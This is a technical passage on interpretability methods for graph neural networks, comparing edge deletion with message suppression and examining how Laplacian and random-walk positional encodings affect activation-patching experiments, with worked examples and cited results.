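Attention layers behave similarly. Suppose a node gives its three neighbours the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we remove the first neighbour. Setting its score to $-\infty$ before the softmax changes the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4, whereas setting its weight to zero after the softmax leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows in an appendix that the first method always gives the second method's weights divided by their sum, which is 0.5 here. Setting the score to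 0 instead of $-\infty$ would still give the neighbour some attention, because $e^0 = 1$.

The effect of setting an edge to zero therefore depends on where the code applies the zero. *COMBINEX* (2025), which describes a search method for counterfactual graphs, argues that setting an edge weight to zero in a graph convolutional layer is equivalent to deleting the edge from the adjacency matrix. This is true if the layer computes its degrees from the edge weights. If the zero multiplies the message after normalization, it silences the message, but the edge still counts toward the degrees. According to Di Mauro and colleagues, the PyTorch Geometric version of GNNExplainer, a method that learns which edges matter, applies its mask after normalization.

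### Zero can be the smallest message

Di Mauro and colleagues did not test minimum aggregation, which He and colleagues used for shortest paths. By their definition, a minimum absorbs zero only if no other message is positive, but path lengths are usually positive.

In the clean four-node graph used earlier for the shortest-path update, $t$ is at distance 2 from the source through $a$, and the route through $b$ has length 5. There are three ways to "remove" the edge $a$–$t$ in the exact algorithm:

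| Intervention | Message from $a$ to $t$ in step 2 | Final distance of $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the edge | none | 5 |
| Set the message to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set the edge length to zero | 1 | 1 |

Only deleting the edge gives the correct distance for a graph without it. Setting the message to zero gives $t$ the same distance as the source, so the silenced edge now determines the answer. In a trained network, a zero message need not represent a distance of zero, but it could still be the smallest message.

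Dold and Aranguren van Egmond (2023), in *Differentiable graph-structured models for inverse design of lattice materials*, solved the corresponding problem for maximum aggregation. Their network predicts the properties of materials built from beams, with each beam represented by an edge. To switch off a beam, they replace its message with the lowest value on any edge, so it doesn't affect the maximum. They keep each node's connection to itself, so a node that loses all its beams still receives one message. For minimum aggregation, the equivalent replacement is the highest value. In the example, the highest message in step 2 is 1003, from $t$ to $b$. Replacing the message from $a$ with 1003 gives $t$ a distance of 5, the same as deleting the edge.

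### What to put in place of the message

If an edge exists only in the clean graph, the corrupted run has no message to copy, so the experimenter must choose a substitute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, mentions zeros and averages.

In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) trained a vector for each layer to replace an edge's message. This removes the information specific to that message but keeps the edge in place. They reasoned that a network trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when nodes have few, so an edge could matter only for normalization.

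In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) object to replacing messages with zeros because this shrinks the messages overall. If the silenced messages account for 30% of the total squared length of all messages in a layer, the mean squared length in that layer falls by 30%. In their measurements, the gap between the original and masked runs widened with depth. Silencing can also, in principle, make the receiving node's state larger, if it removes one of two messages that cancel each other. Instead of zeros, Luo and colleagues use random vectors of the same length as the original messages, which keeps the scale but may point in directions the network never produces. They also found the shrinkage in GIN, where deleting an edge and silencing its message are equivalent, so agreement between the two interventions does not rule out this side effect.

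### Testing edge rankings under both interventions

Di Mauro and colleagues also tested whether the choice of intervention affects which edges appear important. They trained GIN, GCN and GATv2 networks to classify graphs from four synthetic and five real data sets, covering 22 of the 27 possible combinations of architecture and data set. For each combination, they trained networks with 2, 3, 4 and 5 layers from ten random seeds, and explained the predictions on up to 50 test graphs per network.

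They ranked the edges with integrated gradients, the averaging method described earlier for MINAR, here varying a gate on each edge from 0 to 1. Placing the gate before normalization or attention gives a deletion ranking, and placing it on the message afterwards gives a suppression ranking. They then removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the edges in each ranking, once by deletion and once by suppression, and recorded how far the logit of the originally predicted class fell. The ranking's score is the area under the curve of these drops.

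Let $F_{SM}$ be the score of the structural-deletion ranking when the edges are removed by message suppression, and define $F_{SS}$, $F_{MS}$ and $F_{MM}$ in the same way. Then

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M.$$

If $C_S$ and $C_M$ are both positive, each ranking scores higher under its own intervention. The interaction $D$ can be positive even if one of them is negative.

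In all nine GIN combinations, deletion and suppression agreed up to rounding error, as the proof requires. Di Mauro and colleagues excluded the GCN and GATv2 networks trained on one toxicity data set because they had barely learned the task. Of the 11 remaining combinations, 10 had a positive interaction, and in nine each ranking did best under its own intervention. Four examples show the range of results:

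| Data set and network | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| BACE (molecules), GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

On Synth-Dist, where the label depends on the distance between two motifs, the suppression ranking scored higher under both interventions. The interaction on BA-2Motifs was not distinguishable from zero, and it was 0.43 in two-layer networks and −0.92 in four-layer ones. The BA-2Motifs interaction becomes positive when measured with the predicted class's probability instead of its logit.

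The result was weaker for GNNExplainer. When Di Mauro and colleagues built its masks in both ways, each mask did best under the intervention it was built with in only four of the 11 combinations. Part of this may be noise, because repeated runs on the same graph often produced quite different rankings. When they kept the standard GNNExplainer ranking fixed and changed only how edges were removed, its score still changed detectably in seven of the 11 combinations.

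Di Mauro and colleagues do not claim that either intervention is correct or that a higher score means a better explanation. Deletion can produce chemically implausible molecules, and suppression can produce internal states that never occurred in training. All three usable GATv2 combinations involve molecules, so the study cannot separate the architecture's effect from the data's. They chose the logit as the main measure after discarding an earlier run but before seeing the final comparison.

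### One edge, two messages

An undirected edge carries a message in each direction, so software usually stores it as two directed edges, or *arcs*. The main experiment ranked and removed arcs separately. Removing only the arc from $u$ to $v$ leaves the message from $v$ to $u$ intact, whereas removing a road or a chemical bond would remove both arcs.

Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the analysis, treating both arcs as one unit and adding their scores. Each ranking now did best under its own intervention in all 11 combinations, and the interaction on BA-2Motifs changed from −0.263 to 0.332.

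The rule for combining the scores of an edge's two directions can matter too. According to *Illuminati* (2023), GNNExplainer and PGExplainer average them, but other rules can give better explanations. Averaging ranks edges the same way as adding, but taking the larger score can rank them differently, because an edge with scores of 3 and −3 has a total of 0 but a maximum of 3.

For a pair of undirected graphs that differ by one edge, the matching suppression experiment must silence the messages in both directions along that edge. Silencing one at a time instead tests which direction the network uses.

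### Separating messages from weights in a patching experiment

The experiment concerns rankings of input edges, not circuits, so its consequences for patching are an inference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers some support for this inference from language models, where the circuit a search finds depends on which variables researchers intervene on and how they measure faithfulness.

Running a network on a graph and on an edited copy always amounts to structural deletion or its reverse, because the network recomputes its weights for each graph. Experimenters should say so when reporting results. This comparison is the right one for testing how the answer depends on whether a connection, such as a road, exists. Suppression comes closer to testing what information travels along the connection.

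If the question does not settle the choice, the experimenter can change the messages and weights separately. For the node with three neighbours that all send 6, the four possible runs are:

| Messages from $a$ and $b$ | Weight on $c$ | Value received by $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| kept | $\tfrac13$ | 6 |
| set to zero | $\tfrac13$ | 2 |
| kept | 1 | 10 |
| set to zero | 1 | 6 |

The last run is structural deletion. Removing the messages lowers the value by 4 and changing the weight raises it by 4, so comparing only the intact and edited graphs would show no change. The third run is artificial because $a$ and $b$ keep weights of $\tfrac13$ and the weights add up to more than 1. In a deeper network the separate effects may not add up to the total, so it is best to report all four results.

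In a graph convolutional network, a degree-preserving swap avoids the problem because it leaves the weights on the surviving edges unchanged. This does not work for attention, because replacing a neighbour can change the weights on the other neighbours. Attention weights also depend on node states, so silencing a message in one layer can change the weights in the next. The experimenter must decide whether to let those weights change or copy them from the intact run.

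Node features computed from the graph must also be either recomputed or kept fixed when an edge is deleted. Di Mauro and colleagues gave nodes in one social-network data set features based on their degrees, and GIN still produced the same output whether they deleted edges or silenced their messages. They must have kept these features fixed when deleting edges, because recomputing them would have given the two runs different inputs to the first layer.

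## Laplacian encodings in a patching experiment

If the experimenter recomputes the node features after deleting an edge, node degrees change only at the edge's two ends, but features taken from eigenvectors can change at every node. The eigenvector features can also differ between two runs on the same graph.

The *graph Laplacian* is the matrix $L = D - A$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $D$ has the node degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector of $L$ is a vector $v$, with one number $v(i)$ per node, for which $Lv = \lambda v$. The number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $v$ has length 1, then

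$$\lambda = v^{\top} L v = \sum_{\{i,j\} \in E} \big(v(i) - v(j)\big)^2,$$

so a small eigenvalue means that neighbouring nodes have similar numbers. The smallest eigenvalue is 0. In a connected graph, its eigenvector $v_1$ has the same number at every node and carries no information about position. The next few eigenvectors vary slowly across the graph, so they work as coordinates. On a long chain of nodes, for example, $v_2$ runs steadily from one end to the other. A *Laplacian encoding* gives node $i$ the extra features $v_2(i), \dots, v_{k+1}(i)$. Zhang, Zhao and Maron (2024), in *On the Expressive Power of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks*, define both $L$ and a normalized version, $D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$, which many encodings use instead.

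*A Graph Laplacian Eigenvector-based Pre-training Method for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes Laplacian encodings as standard for graph transformers. In the transformer of *Size-Transferability of Graph Transformers with Convolutional Positional Encodings* (2026), only the positional encoder depends on the edges, so editing an edge can affect the output only through the encoding. Other models also receive the edges directly. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives a reason to do this by proving that the first few eigenvectors alone do not guarantee that a transformer is more expressive than message passing.

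### Two valid encodings of one graph

The road with three towns and town 2 in the middle has the eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3:

| Eigenvalue | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0 | −0.707 |
| 3 | 0.408 | −0.816 | 0.408 |

If $v$ is an eigenvector, so is $-v$, with the same eigenvalue and length. This is called *sign ambiguity*. The graph doesn't determine whether town 1 gets 0.707 or −0.707, and $k$ eigenvectors give $2^k$ equally valid encodings.

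The two end towns are interchangeable, yet $v_2$ gives them opposite numbers. *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (Lim, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) explains how automorphisms act on eigenvectors. If $P$ is an automorphism, then $LPv = PLv = \lambda Pv$, so $Pv$ is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. If no other independent eigenvector shares that eigenvalue, $Pv$ can only be $v$ or $-v$. Exchanging the end towns turns $v_2$ into $-v_2$, so the exchange no longer preserves the node features, and an experimenter can't treat the two towns' states as equal when patching.

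Now add a road between towns 1 and 3. The eigenvalues of the resulting triangle are 0, 3 and 3. Every vector whose entries sum to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, so $v_2$ and $v_3$ can be any two perpendicular unit vectors in a plane. This is *basis ambiguity*. If the columns of $V$ are one valid choice for a repeated eigenvalue, then so are the columns of $VQ$ for any orthogonal matrix $Q$, which here rotates or reflects the plane. Two of the infinitely many encodings of the triangle are:

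| Town | Road | Triangle, choice A | Triangle, choice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.707, 0.408) | (0.707, 0.408) | (0.408, 0.707) |
| 2 | (0, −0.816) | (0, −0.816) | (−0.816, 0) |
| 3 | (−0.707, 0.408) | (−0.707, 0.408) | (0.408, −0.707) |

Choice A is identical to the road's encoding, because the road's $v_2$ and $v_3$ also sum to zero. So the same one-edge edit changes every node's encoding under choice B but none under choice A. Under choice A, a network that receives only the eigenvectors cannot tell the two graphs apart. Ma, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Laplacian Canonization*, point out this problem for any two graphs with the same eigenvectors and different eigenvalues. They solve it by multiplying each eigenvector by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which would make the first coordinate $\sqrt{3}$ times larger in the triangle than on the road.

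The signs and bases of the eigenvectors depend on the software. Lim and colleagues found that the standard eigenvector routines in NumPy and SciPy, two Python libraries, tend to differ from one another in the signs or bases they return for the same matrix, although each routine is consistent from call to call. SciPy's routine for large sparse matrices starts from a random vector, so its results differ between calls. An experimenter who recomputes the encoding for each run can therefore give the network two different inputs for one graph. Even with a consistent routine, the signs for two different graphs need not correspond, because the graphs have different matrices.

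Repeated eigenvalues are also common in real data. Using the normalized Laplacian, Lim and colleagues found them in 64.1% of the molecules in ZINC, a benchmark of 12,000 molecular graphs, and in 77.3% of the graphs in a protein data set. They found them in only 4% of the graphs in a computer-vision data set. Large random graphs almost never have repeated eigenvalues, so patching experiments on random graphs could make basis ambiguity look rarer than it is.

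### How one edge changes every node's input

The triangle is a special case because its eigenvalues coincide, but an edit can change every node's encoding without any repeated eigenvalue. Take a road with four towns, 1–2–3–4, and add a road between towns 1 and 3. The eigenvalues change from 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414 to 0, 1, 3 and 4, and $v_2$ changes as follows:

| | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Town 4 |
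|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.653 | 0.271 | −0.271 | −0.653 |
| After | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0 | −0.816 |

All four numbers change, whichever signs the software returns. In a message-passing network with sum aggregation and no encodings, the new edge could affect only towns 1 and 3 in the first layer.

A bound known as the Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far eigenvectors can move. In the version that Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Expressive Positional Encodings for Graphs*, use, let $V$ and $V'$ hold the eigenvectors numbered $s$ to $t$ of two Laplacians $L$ and $L'$. Then there is an orthogonal matrix $Q$ with

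$$\|V - V'Q\|_F \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{8}\,\|L - L'\|_F}{\min(\lambda_s - \lambda_{s-1},\ \lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_t)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The denominator is the gap between the chosen eigenvalues of $L$ and their nearest neighbours. If the gap is zero, there is no bound.

Adding an unweighted edge changes four entries of $L$ by 1, so $\|L - L'\|_F = 2$ and the bound is 5.66 divided by the gap. Two unit vectors with the best choice of sign are never more than 1.41 apart, so for a single eigenvector the bound is informative only if the gap exceeds 4, which is large for a sparse graph. For $v_2$ on the four-town road, the gap is 0.586 and the bound is 9.7, while the actual change is 0.42. The bound is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of a particular edit, but a small gap can still make eigenvectors sensitive to edits. Huang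 and colleagues cite a result that, when all eigenvalues are distinct, there are arbitrarily small perturbations that move the eigenvectors by nearly the size of the perturbation divided by the smallest gap, even after choosing the best signs.

The triangle shows how two eigenvectors can swap places in the order when the gap between their eigenvalues closes. If the new road between towns 1 and 3 has weight $w$ instead of 1, the eigenvectors are the same as on the three-town road for every $w$, with eigenvalues 0, $1 + 2w$ and 3. At $w = 0.99$, the vector $(0.707, 0, -0.707)$ has eigenvalue 2.98 and comes second. At $w = 1.01$, its eigenvalue is 3.02, so it comes third and $(0.408, -0.816, 0.408)$ comes second. In a network that uses only $v_2$, every town's encoding would change because one weight rose by 0.02.

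If the network uses Laplacian encodings, two graphs that differ by one edge are not a minimal pair at the input. The edit can change every node's encoding before the first layer, so the earlier limit on how far an edit spreads does not apply, and there may be no unaffected nodes to check the code against. A component that only reads the encodings can show a large patching effect even if it does nothing with the edited edge.

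The encodings also change the comparison between the six-node cycle and the two triangles. A message-passing network with identical node features cannot distinguish these graphs, but one with Laplacian encodings may, and patching may then have an effect. The cycle's eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, and the two triangles' are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3. Because both graphs have repeated eigenvalues, some of that effect could come from the eigenvector bases the software happened to return.

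### Random flips and canonical signs

The simplest remedy is to flip the signs at random during training so that the network learns to ignore them. This leaves the architecture unchanged, but with 16 eigenvectors the network would have to learn that 65,536 versions of each graph are equivalent. In the ZINC experiments of Lim and colleagues, where networks predict a molecular property, random flips reduced the mean absolute error of one architecture from 0.252 without encodings to 0.198. For two others, they made little difference or slightly increased the error. The main drawback for patching is that the invariance is only learned, so a trained network may still respond to the signs, and more strongly in some components than in others.

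Another approach fixes the signs before training. A rule such as "make the entry in row 1 positive" would depend on the node numbering, so the rule has to use only the values. The method in *Laplacian Canonization*, called Maximal Axis Projection (MAP), does this as follows for a single eigenvector of $L$:

1. Group the nodes by the absolute value of their entries.
2. Starting with the largest absolute value, add up the entries in each group until a sum is not zero.
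3. Choose the sign that makes this sum positive.

For $v_3$ on the three-town road, the first group contains only town 2, with a sum of −0.816, so the rule flips the vector to $(-0.408, 0.816, -0.408)$. For $v_2$, the first group contains both end towns and sums to zero, and the second contains only town 2 and also sums to zero. The rule therefore can't choose a sign, and neither can any other rule that ignores the numbering. An eigenvector has no canonical sign exactly when some permutation of its entries gives its negative.

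MAP can also choose a basis for some repeated eigenvalues, but not for the triangle, because its three towns are all alike. MAP leaves 4.05% of the eigenvectors unresolved in ZINC and 9.61% in a larger molecular data set. If failures were independent, about 28% of ZINC graphs would have at least one unresolved eigenvector among eight. On ZINC, a network with MAP had an error of 0.120, compared with 0.202 for the same architecture with random flips.

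A canonical sign makes repeated runs on one graph agree, but it may not be consistent between a graph and its edited version. Suppose the rule makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive. If the two largest entries of an eigenvector are 0.60 and −0.59, and an edit changes them to 0.59 and −0.60, the rule keeps the sign in the first graph and flips it in the second. All entries then change sign even though the edit barely moved the eigenvector.

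For patching, the experimenter can instead align the edited graph's eigenvectors with the original ones. If an eigenvalue is not repeated, this means choosing the sign of $v'$ that makes $v^{\top}v'$ positive. For a repeated eigenvalue, the basis closest to $V$ is $V'Q$ with $Q = RS^{\top}$, where $R \Sigma S^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $V'^{\top}V$. For the road and the triangle, this gives choice A. Alignment cannot undo a swap like the one at $w = 1$, because the network receives the eigenvectors in order of their eigenvalues.

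### Encodings that ignore the choice of eigenvectors

Instead of choosing a sign, SignNet, an architecture by Lim and colleagues, processes both signs with the same network $\phi$ and adds the results:

$$Z = \rho\big(\phi(v_1) + \phi(-v_1),\ \dots,\ \phi(v_k) + \phi(-v_k)\big).$$

Replacing $v_i$ with $-v_i$ only swaps two terms in a sum, so the invariance is exact. If $\phi$ and $\rho$ are equivariant and no eigenvalue is repeated, interchangeable nodes again have equal encodings. With eight eigenvectors, SignNet reduced the first architecture's error on ZINC to 0.121.

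However, it also loses information. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning*, prove that if an eigenvector has no canonical sign, a sign-invariant and permutation-equivariant function of that eigenvector alone can use only the absolute values of its entries. On the four-town road, this applies to every eigenvector except the constant one. Towns 2 and 3 then have the same encoding, and a transformer with no other source of structure cannot determine which of them is next to town 1. The raw eigenvectors do contain this information, because $v_2(1)$ has the same sign as $v_2(2)$ and the opposite sign from $v_2(3)$, however the software orients $v_2$. So a network with SignNet may solve a task differently from one trained with random flips, and a circuit found in one need not exist in the other.

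SignNet does not solve basis ambiguity. Under choice A, the triangle's first coordinates have absolute values 0.707, 0 and 0.707, so SignNet can give town 2 a different encoding from the other two, although all three towns are interchangeable.

BasisNet, from the same paper, replaces the eigenvectors of each distinct eigenvalue with their *projection matrix* $V_iV_i^{\top}$. Since $(V_iQ)(V_iQ)^{\top} = V_iQQ^{\top}V_i^{\top} = V_iV_i^{\top}$, every valid basis gives the same matrix. For the triangle's repeated eigenvalue, this matrix has $\tfrac23$ on the diagonal and $-\tfrac13$ elsewhere, so all three towns are alike.

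The difficulty arises when an edit splits or merges eigenvalues, because BasisNet has a separate network $\phi_d$ for eigenvalues repeated $d$ times. For the road, $\phi_1$ processes two matrices, $v_2v_2^{\top}$ and $v_3v_3^{\top}$. For the triangle, $\phi_2$ processes their sum. The networks have different weights, so an activation inside $\phi_1$ in one run has no counterpart in the other. Changing $w$ from 1 to 0.99 is enough to cause this. Huang and colleagues had to use untrained weights in BasisNet when a new graph had an eigenvalue with a multiplicity that never occurred in training. A patching experiment on such a graph would partly measure the effect of random weights.

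### Weighting eigenvectors smoothly

The encoding that Huang and colleagues propose, called SPE, avoids the jump by never sorting eigenvectors into separate groups. It builds matrices of the form

$$M_\ell = V\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi_\ell(\lambda)\big)\,V^{\top}, \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, m,$$

and computes the node encodings from them with another network $\rho$. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a continuous $\phi_\ell$ gives them nearly equal weights, so it hardly matters which eigenvector is which. Huang and colleagues prove that for an SPE encoding $Z$ based on the first $d$ eigenvectors,

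$$\|Z - Z'\|_F \;\le\; c_1\sqrt{\|L-L'\|_F} + \Big(\frac{c_2}{\lambda_{d+1} - \lambda_d} + c_3\Big)\|L - L'\|_F,$$

where the constants depend on $d$ and on how steep the learned functions are. Only the gap at the cut-off matters, and that term vanishes if the encoding uses all eigenvectors. They state the theorem for the node correspondence that makes the two Laplacians most similar, but the proof works for any correspondence, including the known one for an edited graph.

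For the road and the triangle, with a function $\phi$ that acts on each eigenvalue separately, the two matrices differ by

$$M_{\text{triangle}} - M_{\text{road}} = \big(\phi(3) - \phi(1)\big)\,v_2v_2^{\top} = \frac{\phi(3) - \phi(1)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&0&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The row of town 2 does not change. In larger graphs the change can stay local too, if $\phi$ is simple. When the encoding uses all eigenvectors and $\phi(\lambda) = \lambda$, the matrix is $L$ itself, and an added edge changes only four entries. When $\phi$ is a polynomial of degree $p$, the matrix combines powers of $L$ up to $L^p$, so only the rows of nodes within $p - 1$ steps of the new edge's ends can change. A trained SPE network need not have a $\phi$ this simple, and leaving out the higher eigenvectors generally spreads the change over the whole graph. A patching experiment needs the change to stay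 near the edit, but the theorem limits only the total change.

Stability can also go too far. PEG, an earlier stable method, ignores the eigenvalues and uses the distance between two nodes' encodings. If it uses all $n$ eigenvectors, then $VV^{\top}$ is the identity matrix for every graph and every two nodes are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the encoding contains no information about the graph. The results of Huang and colleagues on ZINC are consistent with this:

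| Encoding | Error, 8 eigenvectors | Error, all eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.144 | 0.188 |
| BasisNet | 0.155 | 0.156 |
| SignNet | 0.103 | 0.085 |
| SPE | 0.074 | 0.069 |

The same base network had an error of 0.177 without any encoding. SPE's accuracy requires extra memory because it stores a matrix entry for every pair of nodes. In a test on random graphs, SPE ran out of memory at 320 nodes and BasisNet at 160.

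### Patching between two sign choices

Three searches of arXiv found no patching study on a model with Laplacian encodings, though they did not cover the wider web. A circuit study by He and colleagues used networks whose inputs were source marks, positions and edge lengths. Transformers trained to find paths may learn spectral structure, but it is not part of their input. The two checks below therefore follow from the definitions, and their value on trained networks is untested.

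The first check uses the same graph for both runs and changes only the signs:

1. Compute the eigenvectors once and store them. The recipient run uses them as they are.
2. For the donor run, multiply a random selection of the eigenvectors by −1. If an eigenvalue is repeated, multiply its block of eigenvectors by a random orthogonal matrix instead.
3. Compare the outputs of the two runs without patching.
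4. Patch between the runs at every place that the main experiment will test, matching each node to itself.
5. Repeat with other random choices and record the spread of effects.

The graph has not changed, so any effect is an artefact of the encoding. The unpatched runs should give nearly the same output, so the experimenter should again report raw changes in the metric instead of rescaled scores.

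Step 3 alone is not enough, because a patch at one node mixes two coordinate systems within a single run even when the network is perfectly invariant to the signs. Suppose a component multiplies the first coordinates of the two end towns on the three-town road, much as an attention score multiplies a query by a key. The product is $0.707 \times (-0.707) = -0.5$ with either choice of sign, so the unpatched runs agree. If the experimenter patches only town 1 from the flipped run, both coordinates are −0.707 and the product becomes 0.5.

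For networks trained with random sign flips, the spread in step 5 is the noise level. An effect between two different graphs is hard to interpret if sign changes alone produce effects of the same size at the same place. With SignNet, patches after the encoder should have no effect if step 2 only flips signs, but they may have one if step 2 also changes the basis for a repeated eigenvalue. With SPE, the same patches should have no effect in either case, apart from rounding error, provided its cut-off does not separate eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue.

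In the relabelling check described earlier, the experimenter should move each node's stored encoding along with the node. If the software recomputes the eigenvectors instead, their signs may change and the check can fail even though the code is correct.

### Crossing edges with encodings

In a network that receives both the edges and a Laplacian encoding, an edit reaches the output by two routes. Di Mauro and colleagues separated an edge's message from the quantities that the network recomputes when the edge disappears. Node encodings allow the same kind of separation. Write $M(E, Z)$ for the metric when the network runs on edges $E$ with encoding $Z$, and $E'$ and $Z'$ for the edited graph. The four combinations give

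$$\begin{aligned}
\text{effect through edges} &= M(E', Z) - M(E, Z),\\
\text{effect through encoding} &= M(E, Z') - M(E, Z),\\
\text{interaction} &= M(E', Z') - M(E', Z) - M(E, Z') + M(E, Z),
\end{aligned}$$

and the three add up to the total effect of the edit.

Suppose, for example, that the metric is the sum of $(z(i) - z(j))^2$ over all edges, where $z$ is the first coordinate of the encoding. A message-passing layer could compute this sum, and flipping the sign of $z$ does not change it.

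| Edges | Encoding | Metric, choice A | Metric, choice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| road | road | 1 | 1 |
| triangle | road | 3 | 3 |
| road | triangle | 1 | 3 |
| triangle | triangle | 3 | 3 |

The total effect is 2 in both columns. Under choice A, all of it passes through the edges. Under choice B, each route alone produces an effect of 2, and the interaction is −2. Intermediate bases give values in between. The split therefore depends on a basis that the software picks arbitrarily, which is a good reason to align the eigenvectors first or to report the range over several bases.

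The crossed inputs are also useful as patching pairs. Keeping $Z$ fixed while changing $E$ to $E'$ restores the minimal pair. In a message-passing network, the earlier limit on how far an edit spreads then applies again, as long as no other input depends on the whole graph. Keeping $E$ fixed while changing $Z$ to $Z'$ shows which components respond to the coordinates. In training, the encoding always matches the edges, so neither crossed input occurs, and a large interaction may partly reflect the network's response to an inconsistent input.

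With SignNet and SPE, the experimenter has to decide what counts as the encoding. In the ZINC experiments of both papers, the encoder contains a message-passing network that runs on the graph's edges. Using the encoder's stored final output as $Z$ keeps the design to four runs, but attributes the effect of the edges inside the encoder to the encoding route. Treating those edges as a third factor takes eight runs.

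If the encoding is the only part of the model that depends on the graph, as in the transformer described above, the effect through edges is zero by construction and crossing adds nothing. The sign check then matters more, because every effect of an edit passes through the eigenvectors. Encodings based on random-walk return probabilities would not need this check, because the graph determines each probability uniquely.

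## Random-walk and distance encodings in a patching experiment

A random walk on a graph moves at each step to one of the current node's neighbours, each with equal probability. Its *transition matrix* is $T = D^{-1}A$, and the entry $(T^m)_{ij}$ is the probability that a walk from node $i$ is at node $j$ after $m$ steps. Dwivedi, Luu and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks with Learnable Structural and Positional Representations*, proposed using only the diagonal entries as node features. The *random-walk encoding* of node $i$ is

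$$p_i = \big(T_{ii},\ (T^2)_{ii},\ \dots,\ (T^k)_{ii}\big),$$

the probabilities that the walk is back where it started after 1, 2, ..., $k$ steps. For the three-town road and the triangle, they are:

| Town | Road, step 2 | Road, step 3 | Triangle, step 2 | Triangle, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A walk from the middle of the road always returns after two steps, and a walk from an end returns half the time. Neither can return after three steps, because every step switches between the middle and the ends. On the triangle, a walk can return after three steps in two ways, each with probability $\tfrac18$. The value for step 1 is 0 unless nodes have edges to themselves.

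A matrix power is unique, so there is no sign or basis to choose. Relabelling turns $T^m$ into $PT^mP^{\top}$, so each node keeps its encoding, and the relabelling check works even if the software recomputes the encodings. The two ends of the road, which had different encodings with raw eigenvectors, have equal encodings again. The six-node cycle and the two triangles differ at step 3, so patching between them can now have an effect that does not depend on the software's choices.

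On ZINC, replacing Laplacian encodings with random-walk encodings at the input lowered the error of one architecture from 0.202 to 0.122. Dwivedi and colleagues attribute the higher error with Laplacian encodings to the difficulty of learning to ignore eigenvector signs, though the two encodings also contain different information.

### How far an edit spreads

The return probability of node $v$ after $m$ steps is a sum over all round trips of length $m$ from $v$. Each trip contributes the product of $1/d_u$ over the nodes $u$ that it leaves. Adding or deleting an edge changes the degrees of its endpoints and the set of possible trips, but it affects only trips that visit an endpoint. A round trip of $m$ steps can go at most $m/2$ steps from $v$, so with walks of up to $k$ steps, an edit can change the encoding only at nodes within $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor$ steps of an endpoint.

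A degree-preserving swap has a slightly shorter reach, $\lfloor (k-1)/2 \rfloor$, because only trips that cross a changed edge matter and the crossing takes one step.

If the edge 2–7 is added to the two four-node cycles joined by the bridge 4–5, the return probabilities of nodes 4 and 5 stay the same up to step 3, because each node is two steps from the nearest endpoint of the new edge. At step 4, the return probability of node 4 falls from 0.401 to 0.346. Without encodings, a network with sum aggregation could not pass any effect of the new edge to nodes 4 and 5 before layer 3, but with random-walk encodings and $k = 4$, their input changes before layer 1.

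In general, in a message-passing network with $k \ge 2$, editing an edge can change nodes within $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor + \ell$ steps of an endpoint after layer $\ell$, compared with $\ell - 1$ steps for sum aggregation without encodings. Dwivedi and colleagues got their best results with $k = 20$ on ZINC and $k = 16$ on a toxicity data set, so the encodings reach 10 and 8 steps, respectively. Their ZINC network has 16 layers, and without encodings it would need 11 of them to spread an edit over 10 steps. In a molecule of two dozen atoms, 10 steps from a bond usually covers most of the atoms. The edit's reach is therefore limited, unlike with eigenvectors, but in molecules it may leave few unaffected nodes for testing the code.

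Some graph transformers also use the off-diagonal entries. *DiPhon* (2026), which describes a graph generation method, gives each node its diagonal entries and each pair of nodes $(i, j)$ the probabilities of walking from $i$ to $j$. Pair features can change for nodes farther from an endpoint, because the walk does not have to return to its start. A walk from a node $k-1$ steps away can reach the endpoint and take one more step.

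Control edits need to be rechecked if the network has random-walk encodings. For the two six-node cycles joined by the bridge 1–7, adding 3–12 closes a cycle of five nodes, so the five-step return probabilities on that cycle rise above zero. The control edge 3–6 creates only cycles of even length, so all odd entries stay at zero. A component that reads only the fifth entry would respond to 3–12 but not to 3–6, and could be mistaken for a cycle detector. The experimenter should therefore compare the encodings of the two edited graphs as well as their degrees.

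The experimenter must also decide whether an edit should change the encoding. In structural deletion, the experimenter recomputes the return probabilities after removing an edge; in message suppression, the experimenter keeps the original ones. Running all four combinations of old and new edges with old and new encodings separates the edge's effect through message passing from its effect through the encoding. The same method works for eigenvectors, but with return probabilities the result does not depend on a choice of basis. The original and edited runs must use the same $k$ and the same rule for self-loops.

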